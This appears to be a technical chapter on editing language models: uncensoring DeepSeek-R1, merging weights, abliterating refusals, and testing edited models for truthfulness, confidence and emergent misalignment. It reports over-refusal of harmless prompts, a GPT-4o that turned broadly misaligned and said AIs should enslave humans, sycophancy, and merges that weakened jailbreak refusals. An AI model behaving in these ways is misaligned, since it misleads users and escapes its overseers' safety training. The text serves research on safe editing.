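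### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

Two companies edited political answers with far more data. In 2025, Perplexity and Microsoft each retrained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. For its version, R1 1776, Perplexity identified about 300 such topics and collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, according to *R1dacted* (2025). The model card for a smaller version, Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, gives these scores:

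| Test | Original | Retrained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Censorship of Chinese topics (lower is better) | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.05 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| MATH-500 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 |

No capability score moved by more than 0.3 points. AIME has only 30 problems, and the commonly used version of GPQA has 198 questions, which gives it a standard error of 3.4 points, so these benchmarks could miss a small loss in hard reasoning. They would still detect a loss as large as the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost with DirectRefusal.

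Outside tests were less favorable to R1 1776. *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's model card for its rival model, reports that the full-size version did significantly worse than the original R1 on grade-school mathematics in Chinese. Microsoft had an interest in the comparison, but the result is plausible, since many of the retraining prompts would have concerned China and an editor who tested mainly in English would miss the loss.

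*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found a more serious problem in the 70B version, which answered questions on ten groups of sensitive topics when its weights were stored in 16 bits but refused all ten with 8-bit weights. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service was running the 8-bit version. The retraining may have changed some weights so little that rounding undid part of it. Whatever the cause, an editor needs to test the edit at the precision users will get.

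Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1, its version of R1, on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases and another 110,000 on safety. Microsoft then tested it on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 blocked. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1 1776, and its answers scored higher for relevance on Microsoft's own measure. Its general scores were on par with R1's, and it gave fewer harmful answers than either R1 or R1 1776.

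These models are decent evidence that broad retraining can leave capability largely intact, even with hundreds of thousands of examples. The content of the examples probably matters more than their number. Microsoft generated the reasoning and answers in its training set with DeepSeek-R1 itself, much as Xie and colleagues had their model reword its refusals. Most of the training also taught the model to reason before answering, whereas DirectRefusal taught it to stop reasoning.

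Most of the scores come from the companies that made the models, and neither the censorship score nor the relevance score measures whether the new answers are true. Frank's edited Qwen3-8B also stopped refusing, but most of what it then said was invented. These results also don't show whether an adapter would have done as well. Finding out would require training a rank-1 or rank-8 adapter on the same prompts and testing it in Chinese as well as English.

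## Merging the weights of two models

An editor whose retrained model has lost too much capability can average its weights with those of the original. This gives a model somewhere between the two, with no further training or data. Merging can also combine models that different people trained for different purposes, such as a cautious chat model and one that is good at mathematics.

### Interpolation and task arithmetic

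Interpolation mixes each weight in model $A$ with the matching weight in model $B$:

$$M(t) = (1-t)A + tB = A + t(B-A)$$

If a weight is 2 in $A$ and 6 in $B$, then $t=0.25$ gives 3. When $B$ is a trained copy of $A$, the difference $B-A$ is the change that training made, and $t$ sets how much of that change to keep.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector, $\tau$, and add it to other models with the same architecture:

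$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau, \qquad \tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$$

A negative $\lambda$ subtracts the change, which is useful when it is easier to train a model to have a fault than to train the fault away. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues trained a copy on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training on non-toxic comments instead gave 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Each model produced 1,000 outputs, so the difference is 8 toxic outputs against 18, and the advantage over ordinary training could be partly due to chance. Adding a random change of the same size had no effect on toxicity or perplexity.

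Some edits already work this way. Full abliteration turns a matrix $W$ into $W - rr^{T}W$, and interpolating between the two gives

$$(1-t)W + t(W - rr^{T}W) = W - t\,rr^{T}W$$

which is partial abliteration with $\alpha=t$. Scaling a low-rank adapter by $t$ is also interpolation, between the model with the adapter and the model without it.

### Why the models must share an ancestor

The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs and two hidden units. The first unit copies input $x_1$, the second copies $x_2$, and the output is the first minus the second, or $x_1-x_2$. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with the signs swapped to match, so it computes the same thing:

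$$\text{in: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\ \text{out: } (1,-1) \qquad\qquad \text{in: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\ \text{out: } (-1,1)$$

For the input (3,1), both networks output 2. Averaging their weights gives a network with output weights of (0,0), which outputs 0 for every input. Two language models trained from different random starting points have this problem in every layer.

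Models trained from the same ancestor mostly avoid it, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had in the ancestor. They also stay close together. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on how much worse the midpoint can be than its parents:

$$\text{loss}(\text{midpoint}) - \text{average loss of parents} \ \le\ \frac{c}{8}\,\|A-B\|^2$$

Here $c$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the models cuts the worst case to a quarter.

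Models that share an ancestor don't always merge well. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes merging three heavily trained 7B models with their base versions. Two got worse even with a little of the base mixed in, one of them severely, and the third improved only slightly. The suggested reason is that training had moved the weights unusually far. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that stopping training early on the models to be merged improved the merged model, even when it made the individual models worse. A model whose refusals have been lightly edited should therefore merge with its original more safely than a heavily retrained model would.

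### Averaging before and after preference training

Much of the interest in merging as a way to restore lost capabilities goes back to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), in which Lin, Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B to give helpful and harmless answers. Their main method was to generate 32 answers to each prompt and train on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension.

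They then compared several ways to limit the loss of ability, including stopping early, penalising movement of the weights, training adapters and penalising differences from the old model's outputs. With all of them, preserving ability meant getting less reward. Interpolating between the weights of the models from before and after the training gave the best trade-off almost everywhere. Mixing in text from the model's original training data did better than interpolation only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much of that text as preference data.

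Lin and colleagues recommend a merging ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces the loss of capability without hurting the reward. In their formula, 0.2 is the weight on the model after preference training, and the remaining 0.8 is on the model before it. A merge with those weights seems unlikely to keep all the reward, so the ratio is worth checking with a sweep before reusing it.

They also found that averaging only the first third of the layers could improve both the reward and the other tests, perhaps because early layers represent words in ways that every task uses. A version with a separate averaging ratio for each third slightly raised Zephyr-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score, from 37.5 to 38.9.

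### A sweep with measured scores

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged newer base models with their post-trained chat versions and measured calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is always 90% confident but right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. On GPQA, post-training raised the Gemma 3 models' average confidence from about 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

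These are the results for Gemma-3-12B, where $t$ is the weight on the chat model and MATH includes only the hardest problems:

| $t$ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | MATH | IFEval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 44.0% | 0.13 | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| 0.4 | 44.2% | 0.22 | 39.1% | 41.4% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.31 | 47.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.2% | 0.40 | 51.9% | 67.7% |
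| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 55.9% | 75.1% |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 55.8% | 77.1% |

At $t=0.4$, the merged model is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent, beating the chat model by 4.4 points. On a test that long, the gain is far too large to be noise. The merged model's calibration error is also less than half the chat model's. Hu and colleagues emphasise merges like this, which improve both accuracy and calibration. But this merged model follows only 41% of instructions, down from 77%, so most people wouldn't want it as an assistant.

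The merge at $t=0.9$ is more useful. It gains 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro and cuts calibration error by about a fifth, but loses 2 points on IFEval.

That setting doesn't carry over to other models. At $t=0.9$, Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%, although its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard held up and its calibration there improved greatly. Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score fell from 71.4% to 56.9%. Qwen's scores at other settings were erratic, dropping from 50.1% at $t=0.5$ to 32.7% at $t=0.6$, so an editor needs to test the exact merge they plan to use.

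Going past the chat model, with $t$ above 1, only made results worse. With twice the original change, Gemma scored 10% on IFEval and below 1% on MATH.

### Choosing t

The questions used to choose $t$ must be separate from those used for the final score, as with the strength of any other edit. An editor can split each test in two, decide on a rule for choosing $t$, run the sweep on the first half, and then test the chosen model once on the second half.

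For the Gemma merge, the rule might be to take the setting with the highest MMLU-Pro score among those that lose no more than 3 points on IFEval, which is 0.9 in the table. IFEval has 541 prompts, and a score from half of them has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the editor would need more prompts to apply a 3-point limit reliably. For an edit that reduces false refusals, the rule could be to take the smallest $t$ that removes the desired share of them while the model still refuses plainly harmful requests.

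Ilharco and colleagues chose their scaling on held-out data, whereas Hu and colleagues identified their best merges from the same scores they reported. This hardly matters for Gemma on MMLU-Pro, where every setting from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the chat model by about 4 points, but it matters more for Llama on GPQA, where the best merge beat the base model by only 1.5 points.

### What a halfway model keeps

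Half of a weight change doesn't give half of the change in behaviour. Taking the difference between Gemma's base and chat scores as 100%, the merged models kept these shares of what post-training had added:

| Test | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH | 68% | 100% |
| IFEval | 47% | 96% |
| ToxiGen (hateful statements) | 0% | 35% |

The merge that looked best for general use scored 58.2 on ToxiGen, down from 86.4, losing about two-thirds of the improvement. Some of this drop may come from the test itself, because the base model and every merge up to $t=0.3$ scored exactly 43.2, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question. Even so, someone who checked only mathematics and instruction following would have missed the drop.

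Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't quite support this, since all nine Qwen merges scored slightly below the Qwen base model on ToxiGen. The base model is also a low standard for someone who started from a safety-trained chat model.

The same unevenness could affect an edit to values. Suppose an editor retrains a model to discuss a censored subject, finds it has lost capability, and averages its weights with the original's. The merged model might answer half the questions, answer all of them evasively, or keep refusing until $t$ is nearly 1. The first two outcomes can get the same average censorship score, so the editor has to read the answers.

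### Steering with weights

Task arithmetic takes everything that training changed, including things the editor didn't want. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, isolate a behaviour by training two copies of a model, one to show the behaviour and one to show its opposite. They subtract one copy's weights from the other's and add the difference to the original model:

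$$w = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}, \qquad \theta' = \theta + k\,w$$

Subtracting one copy's weight changes from the other's cancels whatever both copies learned. Suppose training for flattery changes two weights by (3,2), and training against it changes them by (−1,2). The second change might reflect the length of the training answers, which was the same for both copies. The difference is (4,0), so only the part that distinguishes the behaviours remains. A difference in means applies the same idea to activations instead of weights.

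Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering on flattery and on deliberately induced misbehaviour. Weight steering often generalised better to prompts unlike the training data, and it could change behaviour further before general capability declined. It also partly corrected models that had become more flattering or less likely to refuse after training on another task, while preserving their gains on that task.

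One possible reason is that a steering vector shifts every activation the same way, while a weight change $\Delta$ adds $\Delta u$, which depends on the layer's input $u$. The edit can therefore have a stronger effect on some prompts than others. It also stays in the weights when someone downloads the model. The method requires two training runs, but the editor can then try different values of $k$ without further training.

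### When two changes conflict

Merging two specialised models is riskier than merging a model with its own original, because each parent's change can interfere with the other's. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two copies with equal weight:

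| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The merged model kept almost all of the refusal behavior but lost nearly all of the ability to grade harm. Guessing would score 25% on grading, so the merged model probably often gave no valid grade. It also refused 19% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model.

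The two weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they didn't cancel each other out. But in each layer, the refusal change was four to five times as large as the grading change. If the changes were (5, 0) for refusal and (0, 1) for grading, their average would be (2.5, 0.5), and half of the refusal change might still be enough to cause refusals. TIES, a popular merging method, drops small changes and, where the remaining changes differ in sign, keeps those with the sign that has the larger total. It did even worse, with 0.6% of grades correct.

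Choudhary and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difference in size between the two weight changes, which came partly from using 29 times as much data for refusal. When they used equal amounts of data, the plain average still got only 10.5% of grades right, so size doesn't seem to explain everything. They suggest rescaling the two changes to equal size before merging but haven't tested this.

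### Keeping safety through a merge

Merging a safety-trained chat model with a specialist that has weaker refusals can produce a model that lacks much of the chat model's safety. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by choosing which weights each of the two models may change.

The first step scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on sample questions, which estimates how much the model would suffer without that weight. The method then keeps only weights that score highly in both the base model and the trained parent. Finally, if a weight matters to more than one parent, neither parent gets to change it, and it stays at its base value. The merged model is

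$$\theta_m = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(m_i \odot \tau_i)$$

where the mask $m_i$ is 1 for the weights that parent $i$ may change and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

These are the results of merging Llama-3-8B's chat version with a version trained for mathematics. The first two columns give the share of attacks or harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better:

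| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat parent | 21.5% | 18.7% | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mathematics parent | 42.0% | 50.6% | 79.0% | 36.7% |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5% | 28.9% | 54.6% | 16.8% |
| TIES | 35.8% | 37.1% | 55.4% | 17.5% |
| LED-Merging | 21.0% | 11.3% | 49.9% | 16.1% |

LED-Merging gave the safest merged model, but every merge in the table was much worse at mathematics than either parent. The chat parent alone would have been a better choice for almost any purpose. According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves 95% of utility and achieves 52.4% on GSM8K. The 52.4% score came from a merge that also included a coding model, and is only 66% of the mathematics parent's score.

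Merging the chat model with a coding model worked better. HarmBench attacks succeeded against the merged model 14.8% of the time, less often than against either parent. It solved 47.2% of one set of programming problems, compared with 33.6% for the coding parent, but scored lower than that parent on a second set, 37.8% against 42.7%. Model Stock, a simpler averaging method, gave similar results, with 17.3% of HarmBench attacks succeeding and scores of 47.0% and 39.0% on the two coding tests.

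Ma and colleagues also tested each step on Mistral-7B. Without the final step, which blocks changes to shared weights, the merged model scored 72.9% on GSM8K, but 63.0% of attacks succeeded. Adding that step reduced attack success to 16.0% and the GSM8K score to 50.3%. The chat parent scored 50.2% on GSM8K, so the step that restored safety also removed nearly all of the merge's gain on that test.

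The merged Mistral was also far safer than its two parents, which allowed 54.8% and 46.0% of attacks. That might be a real improvement, or the model might refuse too much, and the study didn't test for false refusals. A model can also seem safe because it is too broken to give a harmful answer. Ma and colleagues therefore left out the safety score of one 13B merge made with Model Stock, which couldn't follow instructions at all.

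### Merging or training less

An alternative to merging an edited model back towards the original is to train it for less time or at a lower learning rate. If training moved the weights in a straight line, stopping halfway would give the same model as averaging the original and final weights, but real training can follow a curve. Suppose it first produces the intended refusals and only later damages arithmetic, moving from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (1,1), where the first coordinate represents the refusals and the second the damage. Stopping halfway gives (1,0), with all of the benefit and none of the damage, while averaging gives (0.5,0.5). If the damage came first, stopping halfway would give (0,1), and averaging would be better.

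The evidence is mixed on whether merging protects a model's old abilities. Lin and colleagues found that averaging beat early stopping, but they studied broad preference training on a small model, and a narrow refusal edit might behave differently. *Forget About It* (2025) tested averaging repeatedly during training and found that it protected old abilities well, but that lower learning rates narrowed its advantage. *CapTrack* (2026) describes merging Llama-3.1-8B with a copy trained on legal text, using several methods and many merging weights, and concludes that general merging methods are unlikely to protect old abilities without limiting what the model learns. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that people often merge a model with its base to recover lost skills, but that researchers have studied this less systematically than other uses of merging.

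Merging saves compute. Trying nine values of $t$ takes one training run and nine rounds of testing, while trying nine learning rates takes nine training runs. It makes sense to try the merge first, then do one or two gentler training runs and compare the results at the same reduction in refusals.

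## Checking honesty and conduct after an edit

An edited model can keep its scores for knowledge, arithmetic and coding and still become less honest, more flattering or overconfident. In SteeringSafety, for example, reasoning barely changed while social behaviour and moral judgement got much worse. Some of these failures appear only when the model writes its own answers or talks about something unrelated to the edit.

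### Falsehoods in free answers

Abliterated models lose points most consistently on the TruthfulQA benchmark. A self-published study from 2026 tested whether abliteration destroys knowledge or only changes which answers a model gives. The researcher abliterated four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, using Arditi and colleagues' screened procedure, and took the same two measurements before and after each edit.

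One measurement came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations while it processes a statement. For an activation $h$, the probe computes

$$\text{score} = w\cdot h + b$$

Training sets the probe's $w$ and $b$ so that true statements score above zero and false ones below. The other measurement, taken on 790 TruthfulQA questions, was whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a popular false one. Both measurements should have got worse if abliteration had erased knowledge, but the probe's results should have stayed about the same if it had only changed the model's choice of answers.

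In the 27B Qwen model, the probe's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.7%, which is well within chance variation. The share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. This drop is unlikely to be chance, because many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, while Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B showed no clear loss.

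A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation's first number is its component along the refusal direction, and its second number is negative for false claims. The model repeats a claim when the second number minus the first is above −2. For a popular falsehood at (2, −1), the difference is −3, so the model doesn't repeat it. Abliteration moves the activation to (0, −1), which raises the difference to −1, so the model repeats the falsehood. A probe that reads the second number outputs −1 both before and after the edit.

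The loss was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The researcher registered predictions in advance and named Gemma as the control, because it had shown no loss in the first test. An answer counted as false only if two model judges agreed that it contained a falsehood:

| Model | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

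After the edit, 115 of Qwen's answers changed from truthful to false, and 20 changed from false to truthful. Many of the new falsehoods were invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the edited Qwen confidently named one.

This edit would have passed the usual screen, since Qwen's KL divergence on ordinary prompts was only 0.034. The researcher didn't measure KL on the TruthfulQA questions but expects it to be small there too, because a small shift in probability is enough to change a close decision.

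The pairing makes chance an unlikely explanation for the Qwen result, but other reasons for caution remain. The researcher edited each model only once, and a repeat might do more or less damage. The judges came from one model family and agreed only moderately with human labels. The study's page also carries an automated rejection notice from the forum where it was submitted, under a rule against text written or edited with a language model. The rule concerns the writing, not the measurements, but anyone relying on the result should look for independent confirmation.

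Kabir and Tiganj's abliterated Qwen2.5-7B also became more likely to describe things that don't exist, though their Llama did not. The Gemma result is harder to reconcile with other work, because Wollschläger and colleagues found their largest TruthfulQA loss, 8.3 points, in a Gemma model. They used the multiple-choice version, which models can partly solve without the relevant knowledge, so the two results may not measure the same thing.

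Answer length could explain part of the rise. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and judges tend to penalise elaboration. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a model judge wrongly flagged 73 of 138 answers that people had marked as free of hallucination. When the researchers cut each answer down to its core, without rewording what remained, the judge cleared 45 of the 73 and newly flagged only 4 others. The abliteration study controlled for length when the models chose between two answers, but reports no such control for the free-form answers.

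A drop in caution could also explain some of the false answers, since a model that declines a question makes no false claims. Counting true, false and noncommittal answers separately would show whether the edited model had simply attempted more questions.

### What a steady probe means

If a probe's accuracy holds steady after an edit, the activations still contain information that separates true statements from false ones. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers, or that the probe detects truth itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and a model can recall knowledge about a subject and still answer wrongly.

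The paper's experiments with refusal training support this. Researchers trained a Llama model to decline questions where its hallucinated answer did not draw on knowledge of the subject. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where its wrong answer drew on real associations with the subject. Training directly on the second kind raised that figure only to 33%, apparently because those questions' activations had too little in common. Popular misconceptions probably resemble the second kind, so a good probe result does not remove the need to check the answers.

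It is also unclear why removing refusal affects truthfulness. The obvious guess is that the refusal direction overlaps with a direction for truth, so removing the first also removes part of the second. The abliteration study suggests measuring this overlap in each model to see whether it predicts the loss of truthfulness, but leaves that for later work.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found a link that runs the opposite way, in which reducing hallucination weakens refusal. They trained a rank-1 adapter on wrong answers to get a direction for hallucination in Llama-3-8B, then steered the model away from it. At the strongest setting, accuracy on their version of TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. They traced the link to some attention heads (parallel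 units within an attention layer) that contribute to both refusal and hallucination.

If refusal and truthfulness simply shared a direction, steering towards truth should have strengthened refusal, so strong steering may disrupt refusal for other reasons. With weaker steering, accuracy was 15.6% and the rate of unsafe answers was still 2.2%. Both studies give editors a reason to test refusals after an edit for truthfulness, and vice versa, but they don't yet establish a single mechanism.

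### Confidence

An edit can change a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. Fafuła tested this by giving original and edited models reports on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and having them predict whether each share would rise or fall, for 18 separate weeks. The models made each prediction five times, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. None did better than chance, so any consistent difference between an original and its edited copy had to come from inclination rather than skill.

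Abliteration had these effects:

| | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Change in share of predictions that prices would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

The same kind of edit, published by the same person, made the Gemma models less confident and the Qwen models more confident. The effect on Gemma was smaller. Its average confidence hardly changed, although the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. The change in Qwen is more of a problem because its predictions were no better than guesses before or after the edit, so none of the added confidence was justified.

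Gemma used fewer words of doubt but gave lower confidence figures, and its predictions stayed as consistent as before when it repeated them. An editor who checks only the hedging words or only the numbers could get the direction of the change wrong.

Fafuła correctly predicted only the rise in optimism. A planned test of very low confidence failed because almost no answers in any version fell into that range, and the analysis of wording was added later. The study is a single-author draft that covers one task in Polish, using edited models from one publisher whose exact procedure isn't public. It is good evidence that abliteration can change a model's confidence, but only weak evidence of how it will affect another Gemma or Qwen model.

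Faults in the model files nearly spoiled the comparison. The edited Gemma's chat template, the file that turns messages into the text a model reads, was outdated and garbled the system prompt. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the exact text each model received, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed with different tools, and its main finding about confidence disappeared when the models were run at full precision. It makes sense to check that the models' templates and precision match before running any of the tests in this section.

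### Emergent misalignment

Editing a model by training can cause a more dramatic failure called emergent misalignment, in which narrowly trained bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first showed this in an experiment published in 2025 and described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

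As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans.

Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not have this effect, which is reassuring for anyone who removes refusals. Training on the same flawed code did not have it either when the user had asked for the flaws, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the intent the answers seem to imply. An edit to political answers could plausibly do similar harm if its training examples mislead the user.

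Refusal tests are a poor way to detect a loss of truthfulness. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment of training GPT-4o on insecure code. The resulting model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for a copy trained on secure code, but it scored only 63.5% on TruthfulQA, while the copy scored 83.0%.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers an explanation. The researchers separated GPT-4o's activations into features and found one that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on bad answers made this feature more active. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models reduced them. The researchers also produced the effect in a reasoning model with reinforcement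 learning, and it was stronger in a version that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests. This last result matters to anyone who plans to remove a model's refusals and then keep training it.

### Very small adapters

A small weight change can be enough. Betley and colleagues cite cases that needed only a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training such an adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. A benchmark of harmful requests gave no strong signal in their experiments either.

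Repairing a misaligned model can look easier than it is. OpenAI brought GPT-4o's misalignment back to zero with only 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model then seemed to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and bad training could misalign the model again. Anyone repairing a model this way should match the two sets of answers in style and length before concluding that the repair is more than superficial.

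### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test, training 12 open models from four families on insecure code. They used 240 unfinished sentences that favour no particular ending, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had a model score the completions. To isolate the effect of the insecure content, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. They also trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice:

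| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Models that became misaligned | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one run | 12 of 12 |
| Share of the task learned before misalignment appeared | 93% on average | 39% on average |
| Cases where stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task | 5 of 7 | None |

The two models that became misaligned in both code runs were also large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein blame the misalignment on overtraining, which is training that continues after the model has nearly mastered the task. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early, so they lowered its learning rate instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

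Overtraining doesn't fully explain the misalignment, because in the medical results it appeared well before the models had learned the task. Some of that misalignment may be less surprising than it looks, since the test sentences also concern safety and harm. The evidence for early stopping could also miss a small amount of misalignment, because a checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the secure copy wasn't statistically significant, and Schreiber and Goldstein took the latest checkpoint that qualified.

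Betley and colleagues are more sceptical of early stopping. In a 32B Qwen coding model, misalignment became visible after about 40 training steps, while the model was still improving at the task, so stopping then would have kept it from fully learning the task. Saving and testing checkpoints still takes few resources, and it would show an editor whether misalignment appears before the model has finished learning.

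The measured misalignment rate depends on the questions as much as on the model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original eight questions were chosen afterwards because they gave interesting answers, and a set of 48 fixed in advance gave a rate of 6%, compared with 20% for the original eight. Judges also make errors. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that many answers a judge had labelled misaligned didn't seem to belong in that category, so anyone editing a model should read a sample of answers before trusting the rate.

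Misalignment and loss of truthfulness also need separate tests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, 15 cases showed at least one of these problems, but only 5 showed both.

### A checklist

Run each test on the original and edited models with the same prompts, and compare the answers in pairs.

1. Truthfulness in free answers. Have both models write short answers to questions with popular false answers, and to questions about things that don't exist. Damage shows as invented names, dates and details, often inside an answer that is mostly right. Keep the lengths similar, and count noncommittal answers separately.

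2. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief at the expense of accuracy. Ask a factual question by itself, then again after the user has confidently given a wrong answer. If the edited model abandons correct answers more often than the original does, the edit has made it more sycophantic. Include some cases where the user is right, because a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise score well.

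3. Moral and political answers. Use everyday moral questions as well as matched questions about opposing parties or governments, in every language that users will write in. Score each subject separately, since Brazilek and Seawell (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found that later training for helpfulness eroded a model's compassion more in some domains than in others. Include politics even if the edit had nothing to do with it. *Selective generalization* mentions a model that came to prefer conspiracy-theory media after training on seemingly harmless examples of risky economic choices.

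4. Confidence. Ask for a probability with each answer and compare it with how often the model is right. Look for high confidence on questions it gets wrong, and check its hedging words separately from its numbers.

5. Response to system prompts. Repeat the first four tests with no system prompt, with the one users will get, and with any that appeared in the training data. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a model trained under one system prompt may misbehave mainly under that prompt and seem unchanged under another. Try the format of the training answers too, because Betley and colleagues' models gave more misaligned answers when the question asked for them in the form of code.
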